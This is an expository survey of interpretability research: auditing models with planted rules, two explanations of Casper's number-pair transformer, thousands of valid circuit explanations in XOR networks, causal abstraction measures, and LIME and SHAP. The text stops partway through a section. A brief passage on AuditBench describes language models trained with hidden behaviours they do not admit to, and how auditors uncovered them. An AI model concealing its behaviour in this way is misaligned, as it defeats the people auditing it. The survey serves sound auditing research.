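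For models that had not learned to explain their decisions, the agent was right 75.0% of the time from the ten examples alone. With the best internal tool, which estimates how much each attribute contributes to the answer, it reached 79.7%. Tools that do not use gradients gave no reliable benefit. A simple program, given that the rule was a decision tree, took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten examples and reached 77.1% without access to the model's internals. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the exact order is uncertain, but knowing the form of the rule can evidently help about as much as some internal tools. When the models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, asking them for a reason gave 81.8%, slightly more than the best internal tool.

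These results also depend on how the rule was planted. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained new versions of 80 of the same models on the same rules, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of correct answers alone. The original versions had lost some of their ability to hold an ordinary conversation, and the new ones regained much of it. The logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate layers into words, also tended to improve most at revealing the rule where general abilities improved most. A tool may therefore fail to reveal a planted rule partly because the planting damaged the model.

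*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence in 56 language models with hidden behaviours they do not admit to. Behaviours taught through synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those taught through demonstrations. Casper's digit network does not have this complication, because he trained it only on the secret rule and it had no earlier abilities to lose.

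## A transformer that labels pairs of numbers

The second network in Casper's challenge is a small transformer that takes two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and outputs 0 or 1. It has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so one picture can show its output for all of them, with a row for each x and a column for each y. Casper published this picture beside a matching picture of the true labels, and kept only the formula for the labels secret.

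The network labels 98.6% of the pairs correctly and about 175 incorrectly. Casper trained it on half of the pairs. A reader who ran the network found that it labeled 99.7% of the training half correctly and 97.5% of the other half, so about nine in ten of its errors are on pairs it wasn't trained on.

### The labelling rule

The formula, which Casper published after the challenge, adds up a score:

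1. Divide the whole-number part of x^1.5 by 8, take the remainder, and subtract 5.
2. Add 3 if x² < 200√y. (Call this condition P.)
3. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x. (Call this condition Q.)
4. If the score is now below −3 and x + y is below 133, add 5.5.
5. The label is 0 if the score is negative and 1 otherwise.

When x = 16, the remainder is 0, because 16^1.5 is 64, and the score starts at −5. At y = 40, both P and Q hold, so the score becomes −5 + 3 − 2 = −4. This is low enough for step 4 to raise it to 1.5, so the label is 1. At y = 60, P holds but Q does not, because 60² is 3,600 and 600√16 is 2,400. The score is −2, which is too high for step 4 to change but still negative, so the label is 0. Across the row x = 16, the label is 0 for y = 0 and 1, 1 for y = 2 to 48, and 0 from y = 49 on.

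Working through the cases gives a simpler form of the same rule:

| Remainder | The label is 1 when |
|---|---|
| 0 | x + y < 133, and P and Q are both true or both false |
| 1 | x + y < 133, and P and Q are both false |
| 2 or 3 | P is true and Q is false, or Q is true, P is false and x + y < 133 |
| 4 | P is true |
| 5 or 6 | P is true or Q is false |
| 7 | always |

The remainder depends only on x and varies erratically from one x to the next, which produces irregular horizontal bars in the picture. P and Q each switch along a curve, and the third condition switches along a diagonal line. Of the 113 rows, 43 have the same label throughout, 50 change once and 20 change twice, for a total of 90 crossover points. Always answering 0 would be right for about 57% of the pairs, so an explanation has to be right much more often than that to be useful.

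### First explanation: two filters joined by AND

A transformer represents each number by an embedding, a list of values it learns in training (128 values in this network). A third input position always holds the same symbol, and the network gives its answer there. Eight attention heads copy information from the positions of x and y to the third position. Each head mixes the positions in proportions that can vary with the input. A layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons then processes the result.

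Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who had already solved the digit classifier, began by fixing every head's proportions at their average over all pairs. The vector at the third position is then a constant plus one lookup table's entry for x plus another's entry for y. When they plotted these vectors, two directions were enough to separate the classes almost completely. Along each direction, the position is again a number for x plus a number for y, so their explanation has the form

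label 1 if a₁(x) + b₁(y) > t₁ and a₂(x) + b₂(y) > t₂.

They call each of the two conditions a filter. The ReLU neurons do little more than combine the filters with AND, and the shapes in the picture come from the four lists a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂, each with 113 numbers. They think the network memorized the shapes in compressed form.

Their percentages measure several different things:

| Function | Compared with | Agreement |
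|---|---|---|
| The network | true labels | 98.6% |
| Network with fixed attention | the network | 92.9% |
| Network with fixed attention | true labels | 92.7% |
| Two filters joined by AND | network with fixed attention | 97.9% |
| Two filters joined by AND | the network | 91.5% |
| Two thresholds fitted with attention intact | the network | 97.4% |

The filters describe the fixed-attention version well, but that version differs from the real network on 7.1% of pairs, about five times the real network's error rate. With attention intact, two thresholds joined by an AND still reproduce 97.4% of the network's answers. The AND therefore describes the real network well too, and most of the mismatch comes from holding attention fixed.

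They then applied causal scrubbing to the part of the network after the attention layer. They replaced everything outside the two directions with values from other pairs. Within each direction, they swapped values on the same side of the threshold. Where one filter was already false, they let the other take any value, since the AND is false either way. With all these swaps together, the network labeled 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.6% when intact.

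Their summary describes the 94% as agreement with the intact network instead of with the true labels. This matters little, because the two figures can differ by at most the network's error rate of 1.4%. The result is strong evidence for the AND, but it doesn't show how the embeddings and attention produce the two filters. They examined that separately, and only for the fixed-attention version.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not find the formula behind the labels. They argued that nobody could read it off the weights, because the network had mostly memorised its training pairs and interpolated between them to label the rest. They also expected that knowing the formula would not improve their predictions of the network's behaviour. The true labels match the network on 98.6% of pairs, better than any version of the researchers' explanation, but those labels were already public, so a formula for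 them would have added no new predictions.

No one could recover Casper's exact code, even from a complete list of the labels. If we replace the 5.5 in step 4 with any number from 5 up to but not including 6, every label stays the same. At most, someone could recover a short program with the same output.

### Second explanation: a pattern for each row

In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Goldstein (2023) argues that the network does contain a coherent algorithm. Each row of the true labels follows one of six patterns: all 0, all 1, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, 0 then 1 then 0, or 1 then 0 then 1. To label a pair, one looks up the pattern for x and compares y with one or two crossover points. For example, row 30 changes from 0 to 1 at 20.5, and row 16 changes at 1.5 and 48.5.

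This describes the true labels perfectly, but so it would for any picture whose rows change at most twice. The evidence that the network works this way comes from its neurons. Goldstein found four main kinds:

- neurons that push the right-hand part of some rows towards 1
- neurons that push whole rows towards 1
- neurons that push the left-hand part of some rows towards 0
- neurons that push the right-hand part of some rows towards 0

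A row whose labels go from 0 to 1 and back to 0 can come from a weak push towards 1 along the whole row and stronger pushes towards 0 at both ends.

Goldstein chose one neuron of each kind, set the other 1,020 to zero along with everything that bypasses this layer, and added up the four contributions. The sign of the total matched the network's answer on 98.7% of pairs. He hand-picked the four from many candidates, and they did badly on rows with two changes. They also received their normal inputs from the rest of the network, so the test shows how the network combines these neurons to produce its answer, but not how each neuron gets its shape.

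He also disagreed about attention, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected to contain little but noise. He fixed the proportions of most heads and let one or two vary as usual:

| Heads left to vary | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| none | 92.9% |
| head 2 | 97.1% |
| head 4 | 95.4% |
| any one of the other six | 92.9–93.3% |
| heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |

Two of the eight heads therefore account for 6 of the 7.1 percentage points lost by fixing them all. Head 2 is also the only head that learned to favour y's position over x's. A linear classifier given the vector after the attention layer could identify x every time but y only 78% of the time. Goldstein interprets this to mean that the network passes on x in full and y only roughly, which makes its crossover points inexact.

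*Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (Goldstein, 2023), an earlier hackathon project, set the weights of a smaller transformer by hand so that it carried out a version of this algorithm. For x = 40, for example, the embedding contains 64.5. A neuron computes y − 64.5, which is positive when y is 65 or more, exactly where the label is 1. With 26 such neurons, two of them for rows with a single label, the network reproduces all 12,769 true labels.

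This proves that a one-layer transformer can use the row algorithm. The hand-set network is weaker evidence about the trained network, as with ARC's hand-built networks for the second-largest number, and it does not reproduce the trained network's errors. Goldstein also became slightly less confident when he found that a linear classifier applied after the attention layer predicted 85.2% of the trained network's answers but only 75.5% of the hand-set network's. When he changed how the hand-set network combined x and y, its figure rose to 84.0%, but he did not know whether the trained network combined them that way.

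### Do the two explanations conflict?

Goldstein at first suspected that the earlier explanation was mostly wrong. He pointed out that, if so, a wrong explanation had passed causal scrubbing. But the two explanations can describe almost the same function.

Suppose the first filter is y − p(x) > 0 and the second is q(x) − y > 0. Both have the form that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn proposed, a number that depends on x plus a number that depends on y. The label is 1 when both filters hold, which means y lies between p(x) and q(x), the row's two crossover points. If p(x) or q(x) lies beyond the edge of the picture, the label changes once in that row or not at all.

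The only pattern this cannot produce is 1 then 0 then 1, which needs two separate stretches of 1s. Nine rows have this pattern. Giving each the best single stretch instead changes only 41 labels, so two ideal filters would match 99.7% of the true labels.

The neurons also fit this account. A neuron that pushes the left-hand part of a row towards 0 can enforce the first filter, and one that pushes the right-hand part towards 0 can enforce the second. The answer is 1 where neither neuron outweighs the push towards 1, which is another way to compute AND. It would be easy to check whether Goldstein's neurons respond to the two directions that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found, but neither write-up includes this check.

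They disagree about attention. Goldstein has better evidence that something specific happens in two heads, though less evidence of what it is. They also differ over the lookup tables. If the network has only memorised the picture, the entries for y could be in any order that works, but if it compares y with a crossover point, they should rise or fall steadily as y increases. Goldstein found that they roughly do, though the curves were less smooth than he had hoped. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had also noticed that larger values of y tend to raise one of their filters.

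### Why the errors are near the curves

Casper had noted in his hints that the network's mistakes all lie near curved parts of the boundary, while it reproduces the irregular bars very well. This may seem backwards, because the bars look like the harder pattern. His one criticism of the first solution was that it did not explain this difference.

A simple hypothesis is that the bars depend on x alone, while the curves require comparing x with y. The network has a separate embedding for each x, where it can store that row's pattern however irregular the sequence of rows is, and it has about 56 training pairs per row from which to learn the pattern. A crossover point is harder to learn because only the few training pairs near it help locate it.

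The hypothesis fits Goldstein's observations. The network makes no mistakes on rows with a single label, some on rows where the label changes once, and usually more on rows where it changes twice. The hypothesis also implies errors along the straight diagonal x + y = 133, which is another comparison of x with y, and Goldstein describes errors near all three conditions. The number of errors is also plausible, since about 175 errors at 90 crossover points means that the network misplaces each point by just under two columns on average.

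None of this is a direct test. Goldstein came closest when he added random noise to the y embedding of his hand-set transformer. Errors again appeared near the boundaries, but one area looked different from the original, and he called the result "a mixed bag". The errors could hardly have appeared anywhere else, because his network finds each crossover by comparing y with a stored number.

A better test would use the trained network. Goldstein suggested training it for longer, or on all the pairs, to see whether the lookup tables for y become smoother. If the hypothesis is right, the errors near the curves should disappear as the tables become smoother. He had not run this test when he suggested it.

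### Interpolation or a program?

Casper accepted Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's solution, "just with an asterisk" because it lacked the formula. He concluded that the network labels new pairs by interpolating from nearby ones. More generally, he thought researchers may be wrong to expect tidy programs inside neural networks. If so, a good explanation of how a network works may teach people little about the subject it was trained on. He expected very limited progress in thoroughly explaining larger networks on tasks that researchers had not picked for convenience.

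*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) describes how a small transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For inputs a and b, its logit for each possible answer c depends on terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where k is a whole number. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network uses several values of k, and for wrong answers their terms tend to cancel.

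That network first memorises its training pairs and only much later starts to get unseen pairs right, at about the time the circles form in its embeddings. Casper's network has a similar design and uses the same range of numbers, but nobody has found a comparable formula in it.

Its accuracy on unseen pairs doesn't require one. A method that gives each unseen pair the label of the nearest training pair in the same row would make fewer errors than the network. If the training half is a random selection, an average of one unseen pair lies between a crossover and the nearest training pair on each side. The method puts the crossover halfway between the two training pairs, which is off by two thirds of a column on average. Over 90 crossovers, that makes about 60 errors, a third of the network's total.

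Still, this method relies on knowing that neighbouring values of y usually have the same label and neighbouring values of x often do not. The network starts with no information about the order of the numbers, because each is a separate symbol with its own embedding. To interpolate along rows, it had to learn something about the order of y from the training pairs.

Goldstein made a similar point in reply to Casper. A network can both interpolate and follow a coherent algorithm. This one might use an algorithm to combine row patterns and interpolation to find roughly where each row changes. That is the most plausible description on the present evidence, and it makes Casper's question less clear-cut.

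Furman, who believes that deep learning in general amounts to a search for simple programs, objects more broadly that failing to read a program off a network does not show that there is none. He cites an experiment in which researchers applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running old video games. They learned little about the games by disabling single transistors, although the chip was certainly running programs. The objection is fair, but it makes his hypothesis hard to refute. He partly attributes the clean result for modular addition to that network's shallow design, and Casper's network is just as shallow.

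Two experiments from 2026 show that the answer differs between networks. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers on rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray removed the correct output for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from the training signal. Changing any one cell reverses the output, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite output, and interpolating from them must give the wrong output.

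The networks could still get indirect evidence about the missing pattern, because they had to predict several steps ahead and a wrong guess caused errors later. They learned the missing output in 8 of 80 runs. With longer training on the patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Transformers can therefore do more than interpolate from similar examples, though Gray leaves open when this happens in large language models.

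Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for programs directly by translating small trained transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. They then removed every part of each program they could while it still gave the original network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. For networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, this often left a short, readable program, such as one that counts brackets. The method did not succeed for networks that failed on longer inputs. These results support Casper's account for some networks and Furman's for others, although a failed extraction is again only weak evidence that no program exists.

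Either method would be hard to apply to Casper's network, because its training provides no indirect evidence about the pairs left out, and there are no inputs of greater length to test it on.

### Casper's view of toy problems

Casper called both networks in his challenge "completely toy" and wanted future benchmarks to use realistic ones. He listed three ways to test an interpretability tool: whether it helps people predict how a network will handle unusual inputs, change the network's behaviour by editing its weights, or replace the network with a simpler program that does the same job. Goldstein's hand-set transformer comes close to the third, but it replaces the labelling rule rather than the trained network.

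The reader who defended toy problems added that they let researchers isolate one part of a difficulty at a time and discard solutions that do not scale. Another reader argued that toy problems have often led to theories that help with real problems in science. Commenting as scasper, he replied to this second argument that people can write the program for a toy task themselves, which makes its mechanism fundamentally easier to find than that of a task nobody knows how to program. He added that work on toy problems should eventually produce tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives, and that he saw no clear trend towards this after six years of research on circuits.

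The first objection applies only partly to his own transformer. A person wrote its labelling rule, but hardly anyone would guess the rule from the picture, and knowing it does not reveal how the network works. The network was small enough for one person to study in about a month, yet it has been explained in two different ways, and a question about its errors remains open. This is some reason to keep using toy problems, provided that the people who study them do not also choose them.

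## An XOR network with thousands of valid explanations

The two explanations of Casper's transformer may describe almost the same computation, though they seemed to conflict. The transformer is too large for anyone to list every other explanation and check how many would pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to make this possible.

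The team defines an explanation as an algorithm together with its location, meaning the steps the network goes through and the neurons that carry out each step. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data leave only one possible value for it. The team applies the term to explanations and checks whether only one explanation passes the standard tests. Researchers rarely say they assume a single explanation, but many imply it by writing about "the circuit" for a behaviour.

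### Finding a circuit or proposing an algorithm

The main example is XOR. If we call the inputs A and B, two formulas for it are

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

They always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

| Input (A, B) | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
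| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. The researchers delete everything outside a candidate circuit and run what remains. If it still gives the right answer on all the test inputs, they call the circuit perfect. They then try to read each of its neurons as a logic gate. A valid reading needs a threshold that divides the neuron's activations into 1s and 0s, and a gate, such as AND or OR, that produces those values from the 1s and 0s of the neurons before it.

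The other strategy starts with a formula and looks for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. The test is interchange intervention accuracy, which has to be 100% for every step. For example, we copy a neuron's value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0). If the neuron stands for "A or B", the answer should change to 1, because "A or B" is now true and "A and B" is still false. If it stands for "A and not B", which is false on both inputs, the answer should stay at 0. The two hand-built XOR networks described earlier differ in this way.

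### The counts

The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output. It contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, which makes 45,543 explanations. For the second strategy, the team tried only two candidate algorithms. Both passed, and there were 159 perfect ways to map their steps to neurons. (This counts only "minimal" mappings, which leaves out those that are narrower versions of another.)

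Wider networks had many more explanations. The table gives the median number per network.

| Strategy | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the team searched only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. However, the medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one reading of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

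Training a network on several logic gates at once, with an output for each, reduced the number of explanations per gate. The number fell as the team went from one gate to four and did not change significantly after that. They had expected a network with more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

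The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had too many connections for a full search, so they searched only its last layers, which turn three numbers from the earlier layers into an answer, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

### From the counts to the claim

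Several explanations can all be right if they answer different questions or describe a network at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues therefore compare only explanations of the same behaviour of the same network, all made of logic gates. They count two such explanations as conflicting if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons. Thousands of conflicting explanations get a perfect score on the tests, so a perfect score can't establish which one is correct.

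In these experiments, neither simplicity nor the number of omitted parts singled out one explanation. The team also doubts that anyone should reject a completely different algorithm just because it needs one more neuron.

Two conflicting explanations would be enough to prove the point. The large numbers are meant to show that the problem is common and serious, so it matters what was counted.

### What 24 readings have in common

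The paper lists all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network with the same layers. That network had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. The circuit uses four hidden neurons, and the listed thresholds show how each one responds.

| Hidden neuron | Neither input is 1 | One input is 1 | Both inputs are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | above 0.321 | −0.003 to 0.321 | below −0.003 |
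| Layer 1, second | above 0.693 | 0.230 to 0.693 | below 0.230 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.151 to 0.397 | below 0.151 | above 0.397 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.777 to 0.987 | above 0.987 | below 0.777 |

Each neuron's values fall into three separate ranges, one for each possible number of 1s in the input (zero, one or two). A logic gate has only two output values, so interpreting a neuron as a gate requires merging two of the ranges. The first neuron represents "not both" with a threshold of −0.003 and "neither" with a threshold of 0.321. Two possible thresholds for each of four neurons give 16 combinations, six of which keep enough information to compute XOR.

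Each of these six appears four times in the list, because some combinations of values never occur. For example, if the first-layer neurons stand for "not both" and "neither", then on the four XOR inputs "neither" is never true while "not both" is false. Two gates that differ only on that combination fit the next neuron equally well, and the list includes both, with the same threshold.

The 24 readings are therefore six ways of labelling the same neurons. They all fit one description, in which each hidden neuron responds to how many inputs are 1.

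The algorithms that passed in this network are also closely related. The team tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four passed, with 12 mappings in total. One is (A or B) and not (A and B), another is the same formula with the negations moved, and the other two repeat a step unnecessarily. None of them uses "A and not B". The step "A and B" is always in the same neuron, while "A or B" can be in either of two others. These two locations conflict only if someone claims that the step happens in only one neuron. If the network has two copies of the step, each mapping is correct but incomplete.

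The tens of thousands of readings probably do not each describe a rival mechanism, although the differences may be more important in other circuits and networks.

### How much depends on having only four inputs

The ambiguity between gates comes from the small number of inputs, and an intervention can remove it. In the example above, we could create the missing combination by taking the value of the "not both" neuron from the run on (1, 1) and that of the "neither" neuron from the run on (0, 0). The next neuron would then be either above or below its threshold, so one of the two gates must be wrong.

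Only 85 circuits in the first network passed the circuit test by giving all four correct answers. The network has 18 connections, so there are at most 262,144 ways to keep some and delete the rest. But the test only compares the circuits with the network at the corners of the square. The two hand-built XOR networks match at the corners and disagree on half of the square, so testing points between the corners could eliminate many of the 85.

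The digit network is better evidence in this respect because the team tested its circuits on a large set of images. But the task has only two answers, so if the earlier layers have already separated the 0s from the 1s, the last layers only need to pass on one yes-or-no signal, and many circuits could do that.

Some explanations conflict even when every possible input has been checked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons and answers 1 if either neuron is 1. If we delete one neuron, the other still produces the right answer on every input. The first neuron alone, the second alone and both together are therefore all perfect circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves the first two tied, and no rule that treats the neurons alike can break the tie.

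Intervening on single neurons does settle which explanation is correct. If X is 0 and we set the first neuron to 1, the network outputs 1. An explanation that includes only the second neuron implies an output of 0, so it is wrong. The same argument rules out the explanation that includes only the first neuron, which leaves the circuit with both. It was obvious which interventions to try in this network, but in a large one, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the right interventions is an unsolved problem.

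### Language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but compute identical functions. But in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which also studies language models, the different circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits are common on questions where the model is uncertain and less common where it is confident. Two methods of ablation, setting neurons to zero and resampling their values, led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

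Separate networks with the same behaviour can also differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks that track with 100% accuracy whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, a task that extends XOR to longer inputs. The smallest set of neurons that carried this information in more than 90% of swaps had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another with the same behaviour, although this result does not show that any single network has several explanations.

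### Is it enough to predict and control?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and mention a dispute over interventions that may act through pathways a network does not normally use. Defenders of these interventions replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still made prediction and manipulation possible. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

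The comparison with physics works only for explanations that agree on every intervention. The two gates in the XOR circuit predict different results when someone creates the missing combination of values, so anyone who wants to control the network has a practical reason to find out which is right. The standard of prediction and control therefore makes some alternatives harmless and rules out others. How many it rules out depends on which interventions the user cares about.

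For those who want a single explanation, the team suggests stricter tests. One test could require an explanation to account for every part of the network, which includes giving a causal reason for ignoring any parts it leaves out. They also recommend testing an explanation in several independent ways. They are not certain that a unique explanation is always achievable.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

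Méloux and colleagues assigned steps to neurons or small groups of neurons. Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map, which can be any reversible function of a whole layer, can match a network to any algorithm. Their proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces a different pattern of activations in each layer and that some pattern in each layer leads to each possible answer. The map can then work like a lookup table, replacing each pattern with one that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

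The choice of map affected what the researchers seemed to learn. They trained a small network on a task with two pairs of items, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Interchange accuracy with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. The drop disappeared when they used flexible non-linear maps.

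One experiment shows a way to detect such maps. The team fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. Interchange accuracy was low because the map had memorised its examples. In another experiment, they tested maps at several points in a language model's training. The score of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. They considered this suggestive evidence for linear maps but could not formally justify preferring them.

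Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, place the result in an older debate. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. The three authors accept much of this conclusion and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable map exists, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such statement is a good explanation.

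The example uses the same task of comparing two pairs. One circuit works out whether each pair matches, first one and then the other, and compares the two results. Another works out whether the first pair matches, then gets the final answer directly from all four items, with no separate part for the second pair. But the first result and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so a simple relabelling turns the second circuit into the first. Many people would still say the two circuits use different methods.

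Geiger and his co-authors think this intuition is about prediction. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair separately, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this, because it doesn't specify how the system would handle a new kind of item. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how well a language model would do on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

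This reply sets a useful standard for language models, which constantly receive new inputs. It helps less with XOR, which has only four possible inputs, because every valid explanation of an XOR network already predicts the outputs for all four. The nearest equivalent would be to predict the network's outputs for points between the corners of the square.

### Testing explanations against random networks

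The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that researchers make similar mistakes with neural networks and should treat explanations as statistical estimates. It recommends that they state which questions an explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error, and that they report the uncertainty.

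It also proposes a simple check. Apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights and count how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this check to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in each word's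 initial representation and survives random processing.

Comparison with random networks is a good way to rule out explanations that fit those networks just as well, but it can't help choose between explanations with equal scores. All 24 readings of the XOR circuit have a perfect score, so they would all get the same p-value. For such cases, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

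### Comparing networks and comparing tests

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work the same way without first explaining how either works. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour, and check whether the network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The resulting score is near 1 if the variant and the other network are equally likely to be closer, and near 0 if the variant is always closer.

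To calibrate the method, the researchers wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its contents. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores, networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The method can therefore detect degrees of difference, which counting explanations does not show. But it requires knowing which parts are irrelevant to the behaviour, and that can depend on which of several valid circuits the researcher has found.

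Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty measures used to check explanations. They collected ten systems with accepted explanations, including a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, and a microprocessor. They then deliberately broke each explanation and recorded which measures detected the fault. Measures based only on outputs or on the information in internal states were unreliable. In six further experiments with subtle faults, interchange intervention accuracy detected the fault in only two.

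A new measure, Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. It sets several of an explanation's variables at once and compares the results with those the explanation implies. It also adds noise to the supposedly irrelevant parts. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to expose a bad explanation. If an explanation is wrong on only a small share of inputs, the number of interventions needed is inversely proportional to that share.

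In the XOR networks, setting several variables at once can create combinations that the four inputs never produce, which can distinguish between gates that otherwise fit equally well. Adding noise to the omitted neurons would probably reveal when a mapping includes only one of two copies of "A or B". But the measure only evaluates explanations that somebody has already proposed, and the team warns that a sufficiently contrived mapping could still pass.

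## Feature-importance explanations scored on classifiers with known rules

People affected by a classifier often want to understand a single decision, such as why a bank refused them a loan. Feature-importance explanations give each input feature a number for how much it contributed to that decision. They work for any classifier that someone can run because, unlike the explanations of the XOR networks, they don't describe what the neurons do. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods.

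### How LIME and SHAP assign importance

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, replaces the classifier near the input with a simpler model. It creates many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on them, and fits the simple model to the results, with more weight on the closer copies. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the explanation as the model g that minimises

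Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the copies z, and f(z) is the classifier's score for a copy. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the input, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. If g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, the importances are w₁ and w₂.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. It compares the input with a reference input, such as an average one. Let v(S) be the score when the features in a set S have the input's values and all others have the reference's values. With M features, the importance of feature j is its Shapley value,

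φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. This is the average change in the score when feature j switches from the reference's value to the input's, over all orders in which the features could switch. With two features,

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

The importances always add up to the difference between the input's score and the reference's.

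### Importance inside a circle

A classifier with the score 1 − x₁² − x₂² can exactly follow the rule "inside when x₁² + x₂² < 1". The point (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.18, so it is inside the circle.

| Explanation of (0.9, 0.1) | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, copies close to the point | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| LIME, copies spread over the whole disc | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, reference (0, 0) | −0.81 | −0.01 |
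| SHAP, reference (1, 1) | 0.19 | 0.99 |

If LIME spreads its copies evenly around the point, the fitted weights equal the slopes of the score, −2x₁ and −2x₂. At (0.9, 0.1), the first feature therefore has nine times the weight of the second, and at (0.1, 0.9) the two weights swap. A linear fit over the whole disc gives both features a weight of zero, because the score falls equally in all directions from the centre. Someone could wrongly conclude that neither feature matters, although the class depends on both.

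SHAP can correctly rank the same features in opposite orders, depending on the reference point. Compared with the centre, (0.9, 0.1) is near the boundary because its x₁ is large. Compared with the corner (1, 1), which is outside the boundary, it is inside mainly because its x₂ is small.

### Guidotti's classifiers with built-in explanations

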